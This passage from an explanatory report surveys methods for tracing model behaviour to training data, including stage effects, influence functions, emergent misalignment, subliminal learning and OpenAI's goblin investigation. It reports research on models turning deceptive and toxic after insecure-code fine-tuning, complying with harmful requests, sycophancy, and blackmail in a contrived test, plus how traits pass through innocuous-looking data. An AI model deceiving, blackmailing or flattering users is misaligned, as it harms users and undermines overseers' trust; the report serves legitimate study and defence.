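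On a digit classifier with 110,000 weights, the method had a datamodeling score of 0.49. Its correlation with the effects of leaving out single training examples was only about 0.02, though that was as good as the best existing methods on that benchmark. The simulation starts from the finished model, so it does not follow the original training either.

### The effect of a whole stage

An investigator may not need to identify a single document. It can be enough to know whether a fault came from pretraining, a round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage by comparing the model with the one that training would have produced if it had skipped that stage:

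stage effect = m(final weights) − m(final weights with the stage skipped)

As before, m is a measurement such as the probability of a particular answer. All later stages still run, but from different weights. This makes the definition most useful for stages that a developer could plausibly leave out. Without pretraining, a language model could barely write, so pretraining has a large effect on almost every answer, and knowing this does not help explain a particular fault.

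Zhang and colleagues estimate a stage effect without retraining. They take the change made by each step in the stage, multiply it through all the later steps, and add up the results. The calculation includes weight decay and momentum, which is a running total of past gradients.

In one test, researchers divided the training of a classifier for toxic comments into ten stages. The classifier had learned to rely partly on words for race, gender and religion. The researchers estimated that eight stages increased this reliance and two reduced it. The reliance fell when they retrained the classifier without the three stages estimated to increase it most, and rose when they retrained without the two estimated to reduce it.

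The scores can therefore help identify stages worth investigating, but they were less informative when the cause was not confined to one stage. In another test, Zhang and colleagues spread deliberately corrupted images evenly through training, and the scores distinguished corrupted batches from normal ones less clearly.

### How fast the error can grow

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the error of their estimate:

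error ≤ (C × D²/2) × exp(2 × η × Λ × remaining steps)

D is the total size of the changes the stage's steps made to the weights and momentum. The constant C depends on the loss and the measurement, and η is the highest learning rate. The instability constant, Λ, limits how quickly a small change can grow during later training. The remaining steps are all those from the start of the stage to the end of training, so even the final stage has many if it is long.

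With a learning rate of 0.001 and an instability constant of 1, the exponential factor is about 7.4 after 1,000 steps and about 22,000 after 5,000. By this formula, estimates for early stages could be useless, and the growth of 0.4% to 0.5% per step in the arithmetic models suggests that this is a real risk. If the learning rate times the instability constant (η × Λ) were 0.0045, the factor would be about 8,000 after 1,000 steps.

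But the formula gives the largest possible error, not the typical one. Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of skipping each stage. The table gives the correlations across test examples.

| Training data | Stage 1 (earliest) | Stage 2 | Stage 3 (latest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
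| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

For the face photographs, estimates were better for later stages, as the bound would suggest. For the X-rays, the latest stage had the lowest correlation and the earliest had one of the highest. On a simpler test with handwritten digits, all three stages scored between 0.93 and 0.95. How early a stage came in training therefore does not determine how well the method works.

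There are several possible reasons. The bound assumes growth at the worst possible rate at every step, while real changes grow in some directions and shrink in others. The stages also used different data, which may have mattered more than their position. Finally, the bound limits the size of the error, which a correlation does not measure.

The experiments used small to medium-sized models and three stages of training. Zhang and colleagues say whether their method works on large models remains an open question. The evidence does not rule out tracing the effect of an early stage, but checking the result would require retraining, which is least practical for early stages.

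### When later training removes or reverses an effect

An early change can also fade. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of 2, each step multiplies the change by 0.998, so about 13.5% of it remains after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 5,000. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, weight decay alone would shrink an early change to about 5% of its size over 100,000 steps.

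The behaviour can remain after an example's influence has faded. The first of the two identical examples had no remaining effect, yet the model still gave the answer that both had taught. Fading should therefore reassure a developer worried about one bad document only if later documents did not teach the same thing.

Later training sometimes removes an ability, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Whether this happens depends on the data in the later stages. Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier first on upright images, then on images rotated by 45 degrees, and finally on images rotated by 90 degrees. After all three stages, the first still had the largest estimated effect on the classifier's performance on upright digits.

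A training example's influence can change sign during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), Lee, Smith and colleagues studied a small network that learned to list the properties of animals and plants. It learned broad categories first and finer ones later. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it with "sparrow", since both are animals. When it moved on to separating mammals from birds, "dog" made its answers about "sparrow" worse.

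Lee, Smith and colleagues confirmed the pattern by retraining without individual examples and measuring the difference at each point in training. When they removed examples for only short periods, the loss changed most if the removal coincided with the estimated peak in influence. In language models, they found similar jumps in the estimated influence of certain kinds of token, such as punctuation that separates parts of a text. A developer who measures influence at a checkpoint halfway through training may therefore get the wrong sign for the final model.

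### Interactions between stages

Stages can interact like the two examples in the w² model, whose separate effects did not add up to the actual change. An estimate that adds up the separate steps leaves out such interactions.

To measure every interaction between stages by retraining, a developer would need to train a model for each combination of stages. Six stages have 64 combinations, counting the one that skips them all, and many of these would not produce a working model.

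The arithmetic experiments include a clear case of interaction between rounds of training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues pretrained one model with 86 million weights on web text and another on code, without any arithmetic, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. Afterwards, the model that started with code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the one that started with web text solved 26. Control models trained only on web text or only on code solved none.

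MAGIC predicted the effect of removing passages within each arithmetic stage almost perfectly, with datamodeling scores above 0.99. But those scores treat the starting weights as fixed, so they could not show that the first stage accounted for a difference of 104 problems. A developer who looked only at the arithmetic data would have missed the main reason one model did better.

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of dependence, because the model generates its own training data. If someone removes an early example, the model may produce different rollouts, and later steps would train on those. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that this creates two counterfactual questions where ordinary training has one. An investigator can keep the recorded rollouts and ask only how removing the example changes what the model learns from them, or let the model generate new ones.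 The second option captures the full effect of the removal, but replaying the recorded data cannot reveal that effect.

The same problem can cross from one model to the next when developers train on text that an earlier model wrote.

### Suppressed behaviour

A stage of training may stop a model from showing a behaviour without removing what produced it. Suppose a model's output is a × b. The first stage sets a to 2 and b to 1, so the output is 2. A second stage trains only b and lowers it to 0, so the output becomes 0. The first stage now has no effect on the output, because a model that had skipped it would also give 0. If a third stage raises b back to 1, the output returns to 2 and the first stage affects it again.

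A gradient-based estimate would also miss this, because a small change in a does not change the output while b is 0. A stage effect of zero therefore applies only to the current model, and the next update could make the effect large.

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that Ilyas and Engstrom used on Gemma-2B, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Removing the added weights restores the earlier model exactly, including any behaviour that the fine-tuning had suppressed. When fine-tuning changes the original weights, it is harder to know how much of the old behaviour remains.

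The arithmetic experiment is indirect evidence that a test score can miss such differences. Models trained on code and on web text both scored zero, but their training had prepared them very differently for the next stage. The experiment does not show a suppressed behaviour returning, because neither model could solve the problems beforehand. A direct test would compare how quickly a model learns a behaviour it once had with how quickly another model learns it for the first time.

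### The records that tracing needs

Following a change through training requires much more than the finished model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the developer has recorded the path of the weights, the optimiser's state and the training settings. Deng and colleagues rely on a log of the batches and learning rates. For a run that someone may want to trace later, the main records are:

| Record | Why tracing needs it |
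|---|---|
| Starting weights and checkpoints | A replay has to begin from known weights |
| Training data and the order of the batches | Each step's gradient and curvature depend on its batch |
| Learning rates, momentum and weight decay | They determine how each step changes an earlier effect |
| The optimiser's state at each checkpoint | AdamW's running averages affect later steps |
| Random seeds, software versions and hardware setup | Without them, a replay may produce a different model |
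| Rollouts and their scores | Reinforcement learning used them as training data |

Saving the full training state at every step is rarely practical. AdamW keeps two averages for each weight, so a full checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights contains 21 billion numbers, or 84 gigabytes at four bytes each. Saving one after each of 100,000 steps would take 8.4 million gigabytes. REPLAY avoids most of this storage by repeating parts of the run, but only if the developer still has the data and can reproduce the original steps. A developer who has only a few checkpoints and can't replay the steps between them has to approximate the path that training took.

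Developers can also record compressed gradients during training. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes software that does this for every example and notes which source file the example came from. With the software running, fine-tuning took 2.6% longer for a model with 1 billion weights and 11.3% longer for one with 6.9 billion. The two tests used different number formats, so they do not show how the added time grows with model size.

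On a small model, the recorded gradients predicted the results of retraining about as well as the best existing tool of this kind, with a datamodeling score of 0.64. On a language model with 160 million weights, the retraining results were too noisy to show whether any method was better than the others. The gradients were also no better than simpler signals at finding mislabelled or deliberately corrupted examples.

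The records are most often missing when a company builds on someone else's model. Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data, optimiser state or intermediate checkpoints. The company can still record and replay its own fine-tuning, and may be able to trace a fault that began there. It can also run the original model to see whether the fault was already present. If it was, the company needs the original developer's help to trace it further back.

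## Training data whose effects do not resemble it

Training on one kind of text can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so searching the training data for text similar to an output can miss the cause. Such a search can still find passages that the model has memorised, and it takes much less computation than retraining the model or calculating gradients.

### Searching for matching text

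*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds parts of a language model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For one version of the open model OLMo 2, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training.

The search is fast because the tool uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the training text "the cat sat", the index would list "cat sat", "sat" and "the cat sat". The phrase "cat slept" would belong between "cat sat" and "sat", so one of those two entries must start with the longest match for its beginning, which here is "cat". OLMoTrace repeats this lookup from every token in the answer and discards matches that lie inside longer ones.

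Many of the remaining matches are common phrases, so the tool estimates how rare each match is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. It keeps the rarest by this estimate, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, the word-matching method mentioned earlier. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds on average. When GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top-ranked ones averaged 1.82.

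In one example, OLMo wrote out the calculation for the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 while solving a competition problem. OLMoTrace found the same line in the data from the last stages of training. But the model may have learned to do such calculations from thousands of other documents. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence that it is true.

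The lack of a match is not proof either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name interrupted the matching text. A programmer comparing the two pieces of code would probably still notice the resemblance, but in other cases the output does not resemble the training data that caused it.

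### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it give toxic and harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned several models, and the effect was most noticeable in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

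This effect seems to have come from training the model to give insecure code to users who had not asked for it. In one control, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so practice at coding was not responsible. In another, fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not produce it either, so the vulnerabilities alone were not enough.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a later version of this experiment. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, with and without a prompt that recalled the educational purpose.

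| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary prompt | Prompt recalling the educational purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Insecure code for educational purposes | 0.6% | 7.3% |

In the educational version, most of the misaligned answers were about gender roles or what the model would do as ruler of the world. These figures come from training on answers written by another model. When the model was instead trained on answers it had written itself, the educational version produced almost no misaligned answers, even with the reminder (0.05%).

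*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. Telling such a model that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class sometimes led it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while the original model gave none with the same prompt. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts could wrongly conclude that the educational data had done no harm.

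The effect does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirms it in GPT-4o, where fine-tuning on insecure code raised a measure of deception by 23.1 percentage points and a general measure of misalignment by 13.4. But of 12 open models, each trained with two random seeds, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest tested, became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Models that had behaved better before fine-tuning tended to deteriorate more.

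Results for the controls also vary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the educational version also caused some misalignment, though less than ordinary insecure code. In the paper's own experiments, neither version consistently caused more misalignment than the other. The paper also reports that stopping training early removed the misalignment in one open model but only suppressed it in another. The data alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect, which also depends on the model and on how long training lasts.

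One explanation involves features for particular kinds of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a search for such features in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. The researchers added features' directions to the original model's activity while it ran, and the feature they called the "toxic persona" pushed it most strongly towards misalignment. The pretraining documents that activated this feature most contained quotations from morally questionable characters.

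*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

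If this explanation is right, two stages of training contributed to the harmful answers. Pretraining gave the model a villainous character to imitate, and the insecure code made the model more likely to imitate it. A search for training text resembling a harmful answer would probably find the stories about villains. But the model had learned from those stories before it began to misbehave, so they cannot explain the change in its behaviour.

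The evidence about fine-tuning is also stronger than the evidence about the stories. The experiments compared models trained with and without the insecure code, and steering showed that the features affect the answers. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, points out that Vetter and colleagues established only a correlation between the web documents and the features. Testing whether the stories created the features would require repeating pretraining without the stories.

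### Subliminal learning

Data with no visible connection to a trait can sometimes pass that trait to a model. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and tests its limits.

One model, the teacher, gets a prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter keeps only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. A second model, the student, trains on these numbers without seeing the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 lists, then asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each. Some students named the teacher's favourite far more often than they had before training.

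Shared weights can explain this. Suppose a model produces a number equal to w + v and has a preference for cats equal to 3w. The student starts with w at 1 and v at 0, so its number is 1 and its preference is 3. The teacher's number is 1.2. Training the student on that number changes both weights equally, until w is 1.1 and v is 0.1. The student's number now matches the teacher's, but its preference for cats has also risen, from 3 to 3.3. If training had changed only v, the student would have learned the number and its preference would have stayed at 3.

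Nief and colleagues report a more specific explanation for language models, a hypothesis by Zur and colleagues (2025) that some tokens are entangled, so that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers. They also cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who looked for places in the lists where the teacher's special prompt had changed its choice of digit. A student that ignored those digits during training did not acquire the trait. The cause was therefore in a small part of the data, but a person reading the numbers could not have recognised it.

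The effect is fragile, at least in open models. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank, to each of the model's weight matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 added weights instead of the original 16 million.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, the results depended strongly on the rank:

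| LoRA rank | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The best rank differed between animals, and fine-tuning all of the weights removed the effect. At rank 32, leaving out the standard opening prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, reduced the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. When the researchers switched off the added weights everywhere except at the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained for the animals they tested this way. Switching them off only at that word nearly eliminated it.

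Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, which may be true of open models. But Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA also explains those effects. The measurements are crude as well, because a search for "wolf" counts "wolverine" too.

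Given these limits, the effect may be uncommon in practice. When it does occur, reading the training data will not reveal the cause. A record of which model generated the numbers, and with what prompt, would be much more useful than the numbers. Someone who already suspected the numbers could also test whether they were responsible by removing the whole set and retraining.

### Scoring data by its effect on a feature

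An investigator who knows which part of a network produced a behaviour can look for the training data that affected that part. An influence function can do this if the gradient of the test loss gives way to the gradient of the feature's activity:

change in activity when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_featureᵀ H⁻¹ g

Apart from g_feature, the symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) measured the influence of training text on induction heads, which are components that continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", an induction head makes "Curie" more likely to follow. The paper calculated influence using only the weights of the component being studied. Many of the highest-scoring passages were repetitive XML, LaTeX or computer code, and one was a meaningless string of repeated letters. Such text teaches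 a network to copy, even though it looks nothing like a biography of Curie.

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, through the period when induction heads form. Ignoring the highest-scoring passages, which made up at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating those passages made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random passages made little difference. The models' ability to pick up patterns from a prompt rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

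However, the models eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or repeated the passages. Induction heads still improved noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the training examples. The selected passages therefore affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed. The researchers also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but they inspected the top passages without retraining the models.

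*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each trait corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and training data is scored against that direction. Ordinary influence functions can favour examples that share incidental details with the answer, and scoring against a trait's direction reduces this problem.

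One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with about 7 billion and 8 billion weights, on four datasets. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless, and the other half had one kind of fault: bad medical advice, insecure code, offensive opinions or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. The ratings fell substantially on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on the full insecure code dataset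 gave a rating of about 1, and training on just its most influential examples gave a rating roughly ten times as high.

Much faster methods skip the gradients and measure how strongly each training example activates the trait's direction. One took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It worked well when the training examples resembled the trait, as with offensive opinions, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. Gradients therefore seem most useful when the training examples don't resemble the trait they cause.

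In a test on real conversations, a model trained on the 5% of examples that the fast method rated safest followed instructions as well as a model trained on all of them. Its evil rating was 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on all the examples. This makes the method useful for cleaning a dataset, but both ratings are low and do not explain any particular answer.

### Probes and preference data

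Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced an unintended fault in OLMo 2 7B. The model normally refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It had almost always refused such requests before preference tuning, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

The researchers collected 150 prompts that caused the fault. For each prompt, they ran a harmful and a harmless answer through the model as it was before preference tuning, then subtracted the average activity for the harmless answer from the average for the harmful one. They averaged these differences to get a probe, a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They then calculated a similar difference between the two answers in each of the 378,341 training pairs. A pair scored highly if its direction was close to the probe's.

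To check the scores, they removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated preference tuning. The original model had complied with 7.63% of the test requests. The table gives the compliance rates after retraining for the probe, random removal, the gradient-based method LESS, and toxicity ratings from a language model.

| Pairs removed | Random | LESS | Toxicity ratings | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
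| 3,000 | 6.78% | 3.75% | 3.48% | 5.13% |
| 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.90% | 3.30% |
| 30,000 | 6.67% | 5.78% | 3.61% | 2.86% |

The probe was the best method only for the largest removal, but it cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity ratings. The random removals gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so small differences in the table may be noise.

Many of the top-ranked pairs were harmful requests in which the supposedly better answer complied and the worse one refused. Swapping the two answers in 30,000 pairs lowered the rate to 1.66%, but swapping random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%. An automated process had produced the pairs by collecting answers from 20 language models and having GPT-4o choose the better one. The most effective repair was to remove all the data from the four models that appeared too often among the high-scoring pairs, which lowered the rate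 to 1.17%.

This fault was relatively easy to trace because much of it was caused by mislabelled pairs that, like the fault, involved harmful requests. The toxicity ratings were enough to find many of these pairs without any information about the network's activity. Xiao and Aranguri studied only one fault in one family of models. OLMo was the only recent, competitive open model with all the data and checkpoints they needed.

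Other traits may not come from a small group of examples. Nautiyal, Blank and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy was spread across a preference dataset, and they could not use probe scores to filter it out without removing much of the data. If nearly every pair makes a model slightly more flattering, a developer with perfect scores would still have no short list of examples to delete.

Nautiyal also tested whether gradient-based methods could find the source of a behaviour learned through reinforcement learning. The experiment rewarded a small model (1.5 billion weights) for answering the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". An earlier, similar experiment had shown that the rewarded rollouts caused this behaviour. Removing them reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random rollouts had no effect.

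The methods identified training steps with rewarded rollouts about four to five times as well as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. The methods had mostly found steps with large updates. Scores for individual rollouts were also unreliable and changed between seeds. The experiment used one small model and an artificial behaviour, but it shows why tests of attribution need a control such as gradient size, even when the results look much better than chance.

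### Whether a readable model could be traced

If people could read a network's features as easily as they read a computer program, they would know which features produced an answer and could look for the data that shaped those features. This would narrow the search, as it did for Kowal and colleagues, and could also show which part of a training example mattered.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) proposes a method that highlights the regions of training images relevant to a given prediction. Given a training image of a person and a dog, it highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when the test image showed a dog. An explanation of the prediction alone might show that a network recognised a zebra by its stripes, but not which training images it learned this from. Data attribution alone might identify one of those images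 without showing that the stripes mattered.

But a document can strongly activate a feature without having helped to create it. An article published after training ended might activate a feature for politics, though it cannot have changed the weights. Different training data can also lead to the same feature. In the earlier w² model, either two conflicting examples or one quite different example could have produced the final weight of 1.0272. The Pythia models developed similarly strong induction heads whether or not they had trained on the most influential passages, so nobody could tell from a head's strength which data had produced it.

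The language model Steerling-8B is a good test, because its developers designed it to be readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to make predictions through them. The score it gives to each possible next token is an exact sum:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

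The unknown concepts are directions that the model learned without labels. If the known concepts contributed 3 to the score and the other two parts contributed 1.5 and 0.5, the score would be 5 and the known concepts would account for 60% of it. This calculation needs no approximation.

Steerling has no such formula for its training data. To find sources for a passage of output, the software summarises the model's activity as a list of numbers. A small network converts this list to match an index created by a different model, and the software returns the training passages closest to the converted list. Madsen and colleagues call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Removing a retrieved passage from the training data might have no effect on the output, even if the two share concepts. The method would also probably miss causes such as the number sequences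 in subliminal learning, which share no obvious concepts with a preference for cats.

Madsen and colleagues chose similarity over influence functions because the Hessian calculation would require too much computation at this scale. Steerling is therefore not proof that a readable model is impossible to trace. Researchers have run approximate influence functions on larger models, and Steerling's concepts would give such methods well-defined targets. But its weights came from a long series of training steps that all changed the same network, so the estimates would probably have much the same errors as in other models.

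The concept labels could help by letting a developer list every training passage with a particular label. The list would still omit relevant training data, because passages without the label also changed the weights. The concept module contains only 4% of the model's weights, and the rest of the network learned from all of the text.

A developer may be able to correct an output without knowing which training data caused it. Steerling lets them suppress a concept while the model is running, without retraining. But this leaves the training data unchanged, so another model trained on it could learn the same behaviour.

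## How developers have traced unwanted behaviour to a training change

Developers of commercial chatbots have their models' training data, reward signals and earlier versions, so they can investigate an unwanted habit far more thoroughly than outsiders can. But their published investigations rely mostly on comparing existing models and seeing what fixes the problem. They rarely include the most direct test, which is to repeat the training without the suspected cause.

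### Why reinforcement learning makes tracing harder

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from. The scoring procedure can only reward behaviour that appears in those answers, so a small early difference in what the model writes can become a large one later.

Suppose that answers containing a creature metaphor tend to score slightly higher, and that each round of training therefore multiplies the odds of such a metaphor by 1.2. (The odds are the share of answers with a metaphor divided by the share without one.) The result depends heavily on how often the model used these metaphors to begin with:

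| Share of answers at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 27.9% |

If an earlier training stage raised the starting share from 0.01% to 1%, skipping that stage would lower the final share by 27.5 percentage points. Removing the reward instead would leave the share at 1%, which is 26.9 points lower. The two effects add up to almost twice the actual rise, because the metaphors became common only through the combination of the earlier stage and the reward.

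Unlike the example, a real network does not handle each kind of answer separately. Rewarding metaphors in one setting changes weights that the model uses in every other setting, so it can start using metaphors where nobody rewarded them.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. It is the most detailed public account of a developer tracing a model's habit to its training. OpenAI published its figures without the underlying counts, so outsiders cannot check them.

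The investigation began in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

This timing suggests that something about GPT-5.1 was responsible, but a new model differs from the previous one in many ways. OpenAI also thinks the habit may have started earlier. It reported a rise of 175% without giving the starting rate, so there could have been few or many extra mentions of goblins. At the time, the company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

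The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the Nerdy personality came with standing instructions to use language playfully, which OpenAI says explain part of the quirkiness. People who chose it may also have asked more questions about fantasy games. The concentration in this personality helped OpenAI decide where to look but did not establish that training was the cause. Giving an older model the same instructions and questions would have shown how much the instructions contributed.

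OpenAI then examined the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This is the strongest evidence in the investigation because it compares answers to the same task, which rules out differences in topic. OpenAI did not report the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the datasets were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creatures about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

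The comparison shows only a correlation. The reward may have favoured the creature words themselves or playful answers that happened to contain them. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answers and scoring them again. The result would affect the repair, because a reward for playfulness in general could encourage a different verbal tic.

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked how often goblins appeared with and without the instructions during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. This could happen because the model uses the same weights in both cases. A language model gives every possible next token a score. If training adds the same amount to a rare token's score in both cases, its probability rises by about the same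 factor in each. For example, adding 1.1 would roughly triple both a rate of 1% and a rate of 0.01%.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. Another change in the same training run could have raised both rates, so the evidence for this step is also correlational. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would have shown whether the reward was the cause.

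The company suspected that it had then reinforced the habit by including some of the model's answers from reinforcement learning in the data for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search showed that the habit could have spread through the reused answers, but not how much of it did.

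GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so the Nerdy instructions cannot explain its habit. The remaining explanations are the reward, the reused answers or both, and OpenAI did not report a test that separates them.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, an article in The Decoder, quotes it as beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", with an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. The instruction does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without it.

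OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. The drop confirms that the personality was producing many of the mentions in deployment, but it does not test how the model learned the habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. It did not report a measured effect for either change. If the next model stops mentioning goblins, nobody will know which change was responsible unless OpenAI trains versions with only one of the changes.

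### Reusing a model's output as training data

Filtering visible examples of a trait out of the training data may not remove the trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits that Google's Gemini showed after supervised fine-tuning alone: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. Another model, the teacher, had written the answers that Gemini trained on. Engels and Nanda swapped parts of the training process between Gemini and the open model Olmo, and traced the blackmail and the date confusion largely to the teacher.

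They also found small sets of prompts for which having a different teacher write the answers removed both behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. This may be because deletion still left the model with the original teacher's other answers, whereas the new answers showed it a different way to behave. An investigator who had tried only deletion would have wrongly concluded that those prompts played no part in the behaviours.

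Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the data passed on the traits despite the filters. Some examples may have shown the traits too mildly for a filter to catch, or the model may have picked them up through subliminal learning, from text with no visible connection to the traits. The teacher mattered less for negative emotion.

A trait can also survive many rounds of reuse. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports an experiment that started with a model trained on text about owls. The next model was trained on numbers instead, and the experiment continued for ten generations in three separate lineages. The share of answers that expressed the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth, mostly in the early generations. Before any of this training, the original model expressed the trait in none of 300 answers.

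Readings from a probe of the models' internal activity fell more slowly than the visible signs of the trait. In the tenth generation, the readings were still 47% to 58% of the teacher's, depending on the layer. A developer who counted only mentions of owls would have underestimated how much of the trait remained.

The trait faded in that experiment, whereas OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, perhaps because training kept rewarding those mentions. If so, removing the reward would stop the increase, but the mentions could persist through several rounds of training on reused answers.

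### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

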